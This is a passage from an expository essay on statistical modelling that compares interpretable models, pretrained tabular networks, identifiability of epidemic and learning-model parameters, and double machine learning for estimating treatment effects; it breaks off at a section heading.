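*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a public collection of datasets.

In the largest review of GAMs and neural networks, Doohan and colleagues collected 143 papers, published up to November 2024, that compared the two on 430 datasets. By the papers' own assessments, the network was better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM was better on 19% and the two were equal on 9%. The rest had no clear verdict, often because the paper focused more on a third method.

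Doohan and colleagues therefore analysed the reported errors and found that neither GAMs nor neural networks were consistently more accurate. Networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases or more inputs, but the difference narrowed over time. On one common measure of classification accuracy, GAMs did better on datasets of up to 350 cases until about 2017, and networks did slightly better on datasets of at least 2,800 cases until about 2015. Neither difference has been statistically significant since.

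This is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it sounds. For the review's baseline category, small engineering datasets in 2011, the 95% interval for the GAM's typical prediction error runs from 36% below the network's to 93% above it. The individual results, when plotted, centre on equality but vary very widely. Results from the same paper also closely resembled each other, which suggests that much depends on how a research team sets up the comparison.

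Most of the networks were small. About 89% were standard fully connected networks, and 70% of those with a reported depth had a single hidden layer. Where papers gave enough detail to count parameters, the median network had 21, excluding the input layer. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven inputs. The review therefore shows that GAMs predict about as accurately as small networks on small tabular datasets, but it did not cover boosted trees or pretrained models.

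Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test in *TabArena*. They chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates, each with at least 500 training cases, and tried 200 random settings for every method except two pretrained networks, which they ran without tuning. One of the 16 methods was the explainable boosting machine, a GAM that builds its curves from boosted trees. They rated methods on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one of winning a comparison. On one version of the leaderboard, the boosted GAM scored 1292 and the best network 1569, which implies that the network would win about 83% of the time. Elo scores count wins without measuring their margins, so the network's advantage could still be too small to be useful.

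### Pretrained models for tables

Since 2025, the strongest competitors have been neural networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial datasets. The best known is TabPFN, from Prior Labs. A user gives the network a table of cases with known outcomes, along with the new cases, and it returns predictions without adjusting its weights. *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation for statisticians, describes this as approximate Bayesian inference, with the artificial datasets serving as the prior.

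The main reason to expect simple models to predict better on small tables is that they have less to estimate, and pretraining weakens that reason. In the invented example, if pretraining reduced the network's estimation error to the GAM's, the network would be ahead by 0.3 at every sample size. *TabPFN* reports that its pretrained network sometimes predicts better than the lasso even when the lasso's assumptions are true.

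*A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) compared TabPFN v2 with 26 other methods on 261 datasets. TabPFN v2 was the most accurate method on 25% of the datasets, compared with 9% for the boosting program CatBoost.

By September 2026 TabPFN had a clear lead over boosted trees. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1866 for the new version on the TabArena datasets, compared with 1404 for the best boosted trees after tuning, which implies that it would win about 93% of comparisons between them. Prior Labs also estimated that using the best method for each dataset would improve on TabPFN-3.5 by 7.0% and on the boosted trees by 16.4%, so the lead does not consist only of tiny wins.

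Prior Labs is testing its own product, and five of the seven people who created TabArena are now on its team. The product's results were less favourable in a second benchmark, where conventional tuned networks were still the most accurate for predicting later periods, for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, and for very large tables. Those networks are also black boxes, so these exceptions do not support the case for interpretable models.

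Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they cannot. Credit risk is a good test of this claim because nobody can predict with near certainty who will default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 ranked defaulters as riskier than other borrowers more reliably than CatBoost did on 13 of 14 datasets. TabPFN-3 also predicted the size of losses better on six of seven datasets. One complex method can therefore improve on another even when outcomes are noisy.

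The improvement may still be small. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, another boosting program. Prior Labs' leaderboard for all 51 datasets includes no GAM, so the size of the current gap between GAMs and pretrained models is uncertain. Given the GAM's position in 2025 and the advances since then, a readable model is probably now somewhat less accurate than a pretrained one on many tables. An analyst can measure the difference for a particular problem by fitting both.

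The parameters of these networks are also less tied to the phenomenon being modeled than those of earlier networks. TabPFN-3.5 uses the same 220 million weights whether the table describes loans or patients, so no weight can represent a feature of one particular disease or market.

### Readable models without meaningful parameters

Suppose a scorecard predicts reoffending as accurately as the best black box and gives two points for three or more earlier arrests. Anyone can read the card, but the two points may not stand for an identifiable feature of criminal behaviour. The software rounded the number to keep the card simple and selected the cut-off of three because it fitted well, and the result would probably have been different if the card had included employment. Arrests also depend on policing, so the same behaviour would earn more points in a city where the police arrest more people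 for minor offences.

Rudin would accept much of this. She gives past crimes as an example of inputs that predict future crimes without causing them, and argues that an interpretable model can be useful without a causal interpretation. A defendant can check whether the court counted the arrests correctly, and engineers can notice that a model relies on a faulty record. Those are good reasons to prefer the scorecard for decisions about people, but it still lacks the kind of parameter Cox wanted, one whose value answers a research question and whose interpretation stays the same when the model changes slightly.

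A GAM's curves show how risk changes with a recognizable quantity such as age, so they may seem closer to that standard. But *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting GAMs can give different insights into the same data. A scientist who sees a bump in a curve at age 60 would need to know whether it comes from the patients or the algorithm.

### Many readable models

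Breiman distrusted conclusions from any one regression because many other models can be about as good, and the same reasoning applies to Rudin's simple models. In their main theorem, Semenova, Rudin and Parr consider separate balls of radius δ that fit inside the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one. Under their assumptions, each ball contains at least one simple model, so a larger set contains more simple models. When noise enlarges the set, an accurate simple model is therefore easier to find, but there is less reason to believe what it appears to show about the world.

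Near-best models can disagree about individuals as well as about which variables matter. Semenova, Chen and colleagues measure this by the average share of cases on which two models in the Rashomon set make different predictions. If e is the lowest error rate plus θ, the share can be at most

2e(1 − e) + 2θ

With θ at 0.01, the limit is 13% of cases when the best model has an error of 5%, and 45% when it has an error of 30%. The actual disagreement may be much lower than these limits. But on a noisy problem, two equally accurate scorecards could lead to different decisions for many of the same people, and each would come with a clear explanation.

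Rudin proposes measuring a variable's importance across all the good models instead of in just one. Her group's method, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, resamples the data at random many times and finds the near-best models for each resample. It then calculates the variable's importance in each of these models, which gives a distribution instead of a single figure. Researchers can be more confident that a variable is important if it matters in nearly every good model than if it matters in only a few.

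This improves on ranking the variables in one model. In the hepatitis data, ascites and albumin could replace each other, so each would probably be important in some near-best models and almost unused in others. A wide distribution would show that the data do not settle which matters more, whereas a single tree would contain one and omit the other.

The distribution still depends on which class of models the analyst searches. It also measures how important a variable is for prediction, so it cannot show whether draining the fluid from a patient's abdomen would help. To estimate a variable's effect, Rudin prefers to compare each person with people who are almost identical except for that variable. She therefore does not expect one model both to predict well and to explain how the outcomes arise, and her case for readable models does not require their parameters to have scientific meaning.

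## Mechanistic models and whether their parameters can be recovered

The case for mechanistic models depends on parameters with scientific meaning, unlike Rudin's case for readable models. A mechanistic model describes the process that produced the data, usually with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. Many of its parameters are the speeds of steps in that process, so a scientist can predict the effect of an intervention by changing one of them. This requires knowing the parameters' values, but the data may barely restrict a parameter's value even when its meaning is clear.

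### The SIR model

The standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R), which gives the SIR model its name. Its equations are

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Since only a fraction S/N of the population is susceptible, the I infectious people together cause βSI/N new infections a day. Each infectious person recovers at a rate of γ per day, so people stay infectious for 1/γ days on average.

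At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible. One infectious person then infects β people a day for an average of 1/γ days, which makes

R₀ = β × 1/γ = β/γ

people in total. R₀ is the basic reproduction number. The second equation can also be written as dI/dt = γI(R₀S/N − 1), so infections increase only while R₀S/N is above 1. With an R₀ of 3, they increase until a third of the population is still susceptible.

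### What early cases leave open

While S is close to N, the second equation is approximately dI/dt = (β − γ)I, and the number of infectious people grows as exp((β − γ)t). Early growth therefore depends only on the difference between the two rates. The following two diseases both grow at 0.2 per day, which doubles the number of infectious people every three and a half days.

| | First disease | Second disease |
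|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate, β − γ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduction number, β/γ | 1.67 | 3 |
| Share of the population eventually infected | 68% | 94% |
| Early growth rate if transmission is halved | −0.05 | 0.05 |

As the last row shows, if a government halves transmission by closing schools and offices, the first epidemic shrinks and the second keeps growing, even though their case counts before the closures were the same. A forecast of the closures' effect therefore depends on which pair of values the modeller started from.

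The growth rates of the two epidemics diverge slowly as susceptible people become scarcer. When 5% of the population has been infected, they are 0.175 and 0.185 per day, a small difference to detect in noisy counts. Incomplete reporting adds another unknown, the fraction of cases reported. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows that the early growth rate is the same whatever that fraction is, provided it is constant, so nobody can estimate the fraction from that rate.

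Information from outside the epidemic curve can determine γ and therefore R₀. Since R₀ = 1 + (growth rate)/γ, each additional day of infectiousness adds 0.2 to the R₀ of a disease that grows at 0.2 per day. If doctors follow patients and find that they stay infectious for ten days, γ is 0.1 and R₀ is 3. This is a practical advantage of a parameter with a scientific meaning, since doctors couldn't measure a neural network's weight by observing patients.

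Weitz and Dushoff (2014), in *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, applied the same reasoning to the epidemic in West Africa, where people also caught the disease from the bodies of those who had died. They assumed that patients become infectious after 11 days, stay infectious for 6 days and die in 70% of cases. If bodies then remain infectious for four days, each of these pairs of transmission rates produces an epidemic that grows by a factor of about 2.7 every three weeks:

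| Rate from the living, per day | Rate from the dead, per day | R₀ | R₀ if all burials were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The last column follows from their formula, which adds infections from the living and from the dead to get R₀. Safe burials alone would end the epidemic in the first two scenarios but not in the third. Early case counts could not distinguish the three, but contact tracing could help. Of 701 patients, 67 reported contact only with people who had died of Ebola and another 148 reported contact with both the living and the dead, which suggests that bodies caused 10–30% of infections. The third scenario's share, 27%, falls within this range. Weitz and Dushoff caution that the true share could lie outside it if funerals caused unusually many infections. An earlier study had put the share at two thirds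 for a 1995 outbreak.

### Structural and practical identifiability

*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the data researchers actually have determine it well enough. The two rates in the SIR model are structurally identifiable from a complete and exact record of infections in a population of known size, but a few weeks of noisy early counts may not separate them.

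More data of the same kind cannot fix a structural failure. *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) gives an example using a model in which the transmission rate can change from day to day and only diagnosed cases are observed. In the example, two epidemics have the same confirmed cases every day but quite different transmission rates and reproduction numbers. Researchers would need another kind of observation or a further assumption to tell them apart.

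Practical identifiability improves with time, but at different speeds for different quantities. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) simulated SIR epidemics in which the researcher did not know β, γ or the initial share of susceptible people. They measured how much the data raised the probability of each quantity's true value. After five days of observations, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as before. The transmission rate was the hardest to learn, and even the reproduction number remained poorly determined for a long time. Case and colleagues conclude that the SIR model is better at forecasting the timing and height of the peak than at estimating mechanisms. A model with meaningful parameters may therefore be most reliable for forecasting, where their meaning matters least.

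Adding realistic detail makes estimation harder. The SEIR model has an extra group, the exposed (E), who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on:

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

Here 1/κ is the average time before an infected person becomes infectious. Karami and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each of many epidemic models and computed 95% confidence intervals for the parameters. When they estimated β, κ and γ together from daily new cases, they typically needed 30 to 70 days of data, depending on the noise, to get an interval whose upper end was less than ten times its lower end. The intervals were much narrower when the data also included the numbers of infectious and recovered people.

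A narrow interval may also fail to contain the true value. With the longest data series, 104 of 135 estimates had intervals whose ends differed by less than about 26%. But the intervals for 27 of those 104 estimates contained the true value in fewer than 90% of the simulations, even though the data were simulated from the same model that was being fitted.

Karami and colleagues fitted an SEIR model with incomplete reporting to real data, the daily influenza cases from San Francisco in 1918. When they allowed for extra variation in the counts, the interval for the recovery rate still extended to zero with all 63 days of data, so the case counts could not rule out that people with influenza stay infectious forever. Basic medical knowledge does rule this out, which is another reason to use information from outside the epidemic curve.

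### Sloppy models

The difficulty of separating β from γ in the SIR model is an example of a general pattern. Raising both rates by 0.1 per day does not change early growth. Raising β by 0.1 and lowering γ by 0.1 increases the growth rate by 0.2 per day, so after 20 days there are about 55 times as many infectious people as there would have been otherwise. Physicists call a combination of parameters stiff if a small change in it strongly alters the model's behaviour, and sloppy if a large change makes hardly any difference.

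Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, looked for this pattern in 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and the daily rhythms of cells. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, they measured the average squared change in the predicted amounts of the molecules as the parameters moved away from their published values. They computed the matrix of second derivatives of this measure with respect to the logarithms of the parameters. The eigenvectors of this matrix are independent directions in which the parameters can move, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the model's behaviour responds to a move in that direction. The distance the parameters can move along an eigenvector for a given change in behaviour is proportional to 1/√(eigenvalue).

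In every model, the eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly over many powers of ten. In all but one, the largest was more than a million times the smallest, so parameters could move over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest. Most directions also mixed many parameters, so an analyst could not simply sort the parameters into important and unimportant ones. Gutenkunst and colleagues then calculated how precisely ideal data would determine the parameters, assuming 100 measurements for every parameter, each accurate to 10%. In most models, many parameters would still have had intervals whose upper end was more than twice the lower.

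A model can make precise predictions even when its parameters are poorly known. One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Kevin Brown and colleagues had fitted its 48 parameters to only 68 data points, and every parameter's 95% interval spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still gave a precise prediction of how the activity of one protein, ERK, would change over time if researchers blocked another, PI3K. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about interventions.

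Measuring the parameters one at a time would have been a much less efficient way to get the same precision. This prediction depends on 24 of the 48 parameters, and researchers would have to measure each of them to within 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing just that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within 25%. In a joint fit, by contrast, the errors in the parameters compensate for one another. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore advise modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameter values.

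This is not clear support for Breiman, because the model of the rat cells is not a black box. Its equations specify which protein acts on which, so a scientist knows which terms to remove to represent blocking PI3K. The model's structure has a scientific meaning even though the values of its parameters are almost unknown. The SIR example shows the limit of the advice, because the effect of halving transmission depends on the combination of rates that early data do not determine. An analyst can find out which situation applies by making the prediction with many sets of parameters that all fit the data. If the predictions agree, the uncertainty about the parameters does not matter for that prediction.

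Better experiments can reduce the uncertainty, but White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) describe a risk in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*. Every such model leaves out some details, and which details matter depends on the experiment. Experiments chosen to determine all the parameters may make the omitted details matter, and then the model no longer fits.

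### Learning rates in three tasks

Even a well-estimated parameter may fail to keep its meaning from one study to the next. Psychologists often describe learning with a model in which a person attaches a value V to each option and updates it after every outcome:

new V = V + α(reward − V)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If V is 0.5 and the person receives a reward of 1, V rises to 0.55 with a learning rate of 0.1 and to 0.9 with a rate of 0.8. A second parameter describes how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher value. Researchers compare learning rates between age groups and between patients and healthy people. These comparisons make sense only if the rate is a characteristic of the person.

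In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and a correct choice earned a reward 70% of the time. In the second, they looked for coins in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate. The average learning rate after a reward was 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the picture task. These rates differed more between tasks than between people.

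Different averages need not be a problem if a fixed rule converts learning rates between tasks, as one does between Celsius and Fahrenheit. People with high rates in one task should then also have high rates in the others. People's rates in the butterfly task were weakly related to their rates in each of the other two, but their rates in the box task did not predict their rates in the picture task. The learning rate after a disappointing outcome was even less consistent across tasks. It was lowest at about 13 to 15 years in the box task, but rose until early adulthood in the picture task. A psychologist using only one of these tasks would therefore reach a conclusion about how learning develops that depended on which task it was.

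Poor identifiability could have produced the same result, since noisy estimates do not correlate well even if the true values are identical. Eckstein and colleagues therefore simulated people who had the same parameters in all three tasks and fitted the models to their choices. The simulated people's fitted parameters did agree across tasks, and for most parameters and pairs of tasks they agreed significantly better than the real participants' did. The real participants' estimates therefore disagreed mostly because their true parameters differed between tasks.

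One likely reason is that people adapt to the task. When the correct box keeps changing, it helps to give the latest outcome a lot of weight. Another is that the models differed. Only the model for the picture task had a separate component for working memory, and people's scores on that component were related to their learning rates in the butterfly task. Those learning rates seem to have partly reflected working memory, which other parameters captured in the picture-task model. The parameter for random or exploratory choices was more consistent across tasks, declining with age in all three.

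The problem also affects comparisons between studies. The meta-analysis *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* found that all the parameter values varied systematically from study to study. A learning rate therefore belongs below a recovery rate on the rough scale of meaning, because it describes a person in a particular task.

### Two ways of fitting the same equations

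Whether researchers can recover a parameter also depends on how they fit the model. Most differential equations of this kind have no exact solution, so researchers usually solve them numerically for one set of parameters after another until the solution matches the data, which can be slow. *Are Statistical Methods Obsolete in the Era of Deep Learning?* (Wu, Yang and Kou, 2026) compares two methods that avoid this repeated solving.

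The first is the physics-informed neural network. The network takes a time t and returns an estimate u(t) of the state of the system, such as the numbers of exposed, infectious and recovered people. The software adjusts the network's weights and the parameters of the equations together to minimize

average of [u′(t) − rate given by the equations]² + λ × average of [data − u(t)]²

The first term penalizes curves that violate the equations, and the second penalizes curves that miss the data. The analyst chooses λ to balance the two. The idea is older than its use with neural networks. The meteorologist Yoshikazu Sasaki combined such terms in this way in the 1950s, according to *A Statistician's Overview of Mechanistic-Informed Modeling* (Wikle, North and colleagues, 2025).

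The second method, MAGI, uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. It restricts the distribution to curves that satisfy the equations at a grid of times and updates it with the data. This gives a range of plausible values for every parameter, whereas a standard physics-informed network gives a single estimate.

Wu and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics from the SEIR model with an R₀ of 10. Each dataset had 41 observation times and 15% noise and ended while infections were still rising. They tried many versions of the network and reported the most accurate one for each λ, which gave the network an advantage it would not have in practice.

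When the data included all the groups, the two methods estimated β and R₀ about equally well, but the network's forecasts were worse and it sometimes produced a curve that did not fit the data at all. In a more realistic test without data on the exposed group, MAGI was clearly more accurate for β, κ, R₀ and the time and height of the peak. The two methods were still about equal for γ, the rate of movement between two observed groups. MAGI's 95% intervals contained the true values of the three rates in 91–94% of the datasets.

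The second test used the Lorenz equations, a famous example of chaos:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(ρ − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and b = 8/3, the solution swings back and forth forever, and tiny differences at the start soon lead to completely different paths. The data covered all three components at 81 times, with 5% noise. MAGI reconstructed the path more accurately than any version of the network and had the smallest errors for b. The best networks estimated ρ about as well as MAGI, and some estimated σ better. The network's accuracy depended heavily on λ, and a poor choice often produced an almost flat line.

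Two of the three researchers had helped to develop MAGI, and the comparison favours it in one respect, because MAGI needed hand-chosen settings when the exposed group was missing. More importantly, both methods estimate the same β, κ and γ in the same equations, and the network's weights serve only to draw a curve. The comparison therefore tests which method recovers meaningful parameters more reliably, rather than comparing a meaningful model with a black box. Both methods also received the correct equations, so the results do not show how either would perform if the equations were wrong.

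### Neural networks inside the equations

When scientists know only part of a process, they can use a neural network to represent the rest inside the differential equations. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*, describe these universal differential equations as a way to make mechanistic models more flexible. Here the network is a term in the equations, whereas the physics-informed network above approximates the solution of known equations. Researchers hope the hybrid will predict as well as a black box and still have parameters that a scientist can interpret.

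The network can, however, take over part of what a named parameter was supposed to measure. Suppose an analyst worries that the SIR model omits something and adds a network f that depends on the number of infectious people:

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI + f(I)

Suppose also that in reality nothing is missing, and that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.3. The fitted model might have a γ of 0.3 and a network that always returns zero. But it might also have a γ of 0.1 and a network that returns −0.2I, because the two versions add up to the same equation. They predict the same number of infectious people on each day, so no amount of data on that number can distinguish them. γ was structurally identifiable in the original model, but adding the network makes it unidentifiable.

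The error becomes visible when someone uses the parameter to predict the effect of a treatment. Suppose a new drug raises the recovery rate by half. The true rate rises from 0.3 to 0.45 per day, and early growth falls from 0.2 to 0.05 per day. In the second version of the hybrid, γ rises from 0.1 to 0.15 while the network's contribution stays the same, so the predicted growth rate is 0.15 per day. The model predicts that the number of infectious people will double in less than five days, when it would actually take about 14. The prediction is wrong even though the model fits all the earlier data perfectly and has a parameter labelled "recovery rate".

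One remedy is to penalize the size of the network's contribution, so that the named parameters account for as much of the data as possible. In this example, that gives the right answer, a γ of 0.3 and a network that returns zero. But suppose that people really recover at a rate of 0.2 and that health workers isolate infectious people at a rate of 0.1. The smallest possible contribution from the network is still zero, and γ is again 0.3. γ is now the rate at which people stop infecting others for any reason, which is meaningful but is not the recovery rate.

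Weather forecasters face a similar choice when they combine observations with a physical model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Wikle and colleagues describe a strong version of the method, in which the estimate must follow the model's equations exactly, and a weak version, which allows for errors in the equations. For a single quantity, and leaving aside a term for the starting estimate, the weak version minimizes

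Σ(observation − state)²/r + Σ(next state − model's forecast of it)²/q

where r is the variance of the measurement errors and q the variance of the model's own errors. A small q forces the estimate to follow the equations, and a large q lets it depart from them. Forecasters have to assume q or estimate it separately. The penalty in a hybrid model works in much the same way, so the estimate of γ can depend on how wrong the analyst expects the equations to be.

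Using additional data is often better. If researchers also count recoveries, the equation dR/dt = γI determines γ directly, as long as the network does not also appear in that equation. Doctors could also measure the infectious period in individual patients, and the analyst could then fix γ at the value this implies or give it a narrow prior distribution.

An analyst can also restrict what the network can represent, for example to how transmission depends on temperature, by replacing β with β·f(temperature). Doubling β and halving f would leave the product unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale, perhaps by requiring f to equal 1 at 10 °C. β is then the transmission rate at 10 °C, just as Laura's intercept had a stable meaning once she centred the grades at a fixed value. The restriction can still fail if the temperature falls steadily during a single outbreak, because the network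 could then use temperature as a substitute for time and absorb other changes. Including outbreaks from several cities, at different stages but at the same temperature, would make it harder for the network to do this.

Before relying on a hybrid, an analyst can simulate data with a known recovery rate, fit the hybrid from several random starts, and check whether the estimated rates match the known one. Eckstein and colleagues checked their learning models in the same way.

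## Defining the quantity first and estimating it with flexible learners

A neural network inside a mechanistic model can absorb part of what a named parameter should measure. Many statisticians and economists try to keep the flexible model separate from the quantity they want to learn by defining that quantity, called the estimand, before they choose a model. The average effect of a treatment, for example, is the average outcome if everyone received it minus the average outcome if nobody did. This definition contains no formula for how outcomes arise, so the effect can have a scientific meaning even if no part of the fitted model does. Black-box models can then estimate whatever the calculation requires.

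### What a coefficient means when the model is wrong

In an ordinary regression, the coefficients get their meaning from the model, which may be wrong. Suppose y is exactly x² and an analyst fits a straight line by minimizing squared error. The best line has a slope of 1 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 if x is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The relationship between x and y is the same in both cases, so the slope depends on which values of x were sampled as well as on that relationship.

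Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, accept this dependence and build it into the definition. They define the coefficients as those of the linear formula with the smallest expected squared error in the population. Statisticians call such a coefficient a projection parameter, and it exists whether or not the true relationship is straight. With one input, it is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of cases, with more weight on pairs whose inputs are far apart. For y = x², the slope between two cases is

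(x² − x′²)/(x − x′) = x + x′

which averages 1 in the first study and 3 in the second.

The same problem could affect Laura's line for the school grades. Her slope of 0.77 would apply to a school with stronger pupils only if the relationship is a straight line. Berk and colleagues describe a similar problem in studies of pay. If income rises with education along the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education, straight lines fitted to each group will have different slopes. An analyst could wrongly conclude that employers reward men's and women's education differently.

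A wrong model also makes the usual standard errors unreliable. Berk and colleagues modelled the number of charges that police filed against 10,000 arrested people. The coefficient for age at first charge had a p-value of 0.001 with the usual standard error, but 0.19 with one that does not assume the model is correct.

When a regression has several inputs, a projection parameter may not describe the relationship of interest. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a population has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old patients. The outcome is 1 for the young and the old and 0 for the middle-aged. Doctors treat 80% of the young and the old but only 20% of the middle-aged. If the analyst codes age as −1, 0 and 1 and regresses the outcome on age and treatment, the treatment's coefficient is 0.56. A straight line cannot represent the U-shaped effect of age, so the treatment coefficient reflects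 part of it. Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, simulated a similar failure. Their logistic regression left out a squared term, and the coefficient of interest settled at −0.28 in very large samples, although the true value was 0.3.

### Regressing residuals on residuals

A partially linear model avoids this failure by leaving the shape of the other inputs' effects open:

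Y = θD + h(X) + ε

Here D is the treatment, X contains the other inputs, h is an unknown function and ε is noise that averages to zero for every combination of D and X. The analyst is interested only in θ. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Y is the logarithm of the time until someone takes a task, D is the logarithm of the pay, and X includes the written description of the task. No theory gives a formula for the effect of a description, but θ still measures how strongly pay attracts workers.

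To get rid of h, take the average of both sides among cases with the same X:

E[Y | X] = θE[D | X] + h(X)

Subtracting this from the model gives

Y − E[Y | X] = θ(D − E[D | X]) + ε

The unknown function has disappeared. What remains are two prediction problems, predicting the outcome from X and predicting the treatment from X, and any learning algorithm can attempt them. The analyst computes the prediction errors, or residuals, and regresses one set on the other:

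estimate of θ = Σ(D residual × Y residual) / Σ(D residual)²

In the example with three age groups, age predicts the outcome perfectly. Every outcome residual is therefore zero, and so is the estimated effect.

### Why small errors nearly cancel

The learned predictions will never be exactly right. Let a(X) be the error in the predicted outcome, b(X) the error in the predicted treatment, and V the true treatment residual, D − E[D | X]. Multiplying out the formula shows that in a large sample the estimate differs from θ by

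(average of ab − θ × average of b²) / (average of V² + average of b²)

The errors enter only as products or squares, so small errors have a very small effect. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, compare the residual-based method with a naive one, which learns h with a black box, subtracts it from Y and regresses the rest on D. Suppose that θ is 2, that half the people receive the treatment at random, and that every prediction is 0.1 too high. The naive estimate is 0.1 too low and the residual-based estimate is 0.04 too low. If the predictions are only 0.01 too high, the estimates are 0.01 and 0.0004 too low, respectively. This insensitivity to small errors is called Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

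The formula also shows how fast the learners' errors must shrink as the data grow. With n cases, the standard error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), and a confidence interval is valid only if the bias shrinks faster. If both learners' typical errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), their product shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), which is just too slow. So with 16 times as much data, the learners must more than halve their errors. A good model of the treatment can make up for a poor model of the outcome, but not the reverse, because the formula also contains b squared. In a randomized trial, the researchers know the probability of treatment, so b is zero and errors in the predicted outcome cause no bias.

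### Splitting the data

The cancellation fails if the analyst fits the learners and computes the residuals on the same cases. In the extreme case, a learner reproduces every outcome in its training data, so all the outcome residuals are zero and the estimate of θ is zero whatever the true effect.

Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. As in cross-validation, the analyst divides the data at random and computes each case's residuals with learners fitted to the other parts, so every case contributes to the final regression. They use the name double machine learning for cross-fitting combined with a formula that has the cancelling property. If the learners improve fast enough as the sample grows, the analyst can compute the standard error as if the learned functions were known.

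Ahrens and colleagues showed how much the splitting matters in simulations where the true effect was zero. Each simulation had 1,000 cases and 200 instruments, which are variables that influence the treatment but affect the outcome only through it. With boosted trees and no splitting, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in all 1,000 simulations. With cross-fitting, it contained zero in 96% of them.

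Randomly dividing the data adds some variation to the estimates. In data on 656 American households, Ahrens and colleagues estimated how much a hospital stay raised out-of-pocket medical spending. For one group of households, five random divisions gave estimates between $3,204 and $3,486, with standard errors of about $950. They recommend repeating the division several times and reporting the median estimate.

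### Logistic regression and its relatives

For yes-or-no outcomes, Vansteelandt and Dukes start from a similar model on the log-odds scale, or on another scale g that suits the outcome:

g(average of Y) = βD + h(X)

They treat the model as a way of choosing a summary, without assuming that it is true. For a yes-or-no treatment, let π(X) be the probability of receiving it. Their estimand is

average of π(X)(1 − π(X)) × [g(average if treated) − g(average if untreated)] / average of π(X)(1 − π(X))

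where the two averages inside the brackets are for people with the same X. If the model is correct, the difference in brackets is β for everyone and the estimand equals β. If the model is wrong, the estimand is still a weighted average of the associations between treatment and outcome at each X. A more general version covers exposures measured on a scale, such as a mother's age.

For the log-odds scale, the analyst first learns each person's probability p of the outcome, given treatment and X, and the probability π of treatment. The next step is to compute an adjusted outcome,

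log odds of p − average log odds at that X + (Y − p)/[p(1 − p)]

and regress it on D − π. The last term corrects for errors in p. Without the log-odds transformation, the adjusted outcome is simply Y − E[Y | X], and the method reduces to regressing residuals on residuals.

In two simulations where the log odds ratio varied between people, the method's 95% intervals covered the estimand in 92% and 90% of samples of 2,000 cases. Intervals from an earlier method that assumed a constant log odds ratio covered that method's own target in only 6% and 43%. Vansteelandt and Dukes also applied their approach to 2,500 births in Washington State, to see whether a programme for low-income mothers affected birth weight. An ordinary regression estimated an effect of −14 grams (95% interval −76 to 49), and the new method estimated −4 grams (−72 to 65). The choice of method hardly mattered here, because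 both intervals included moderate benefit and moderate harm.

The approach does not solve the odds ratio's other problem, non-collapsibility. The estimand averages the log odds ratios from each value of X, so it can still change when researchers add another input to X.

### When effects vary

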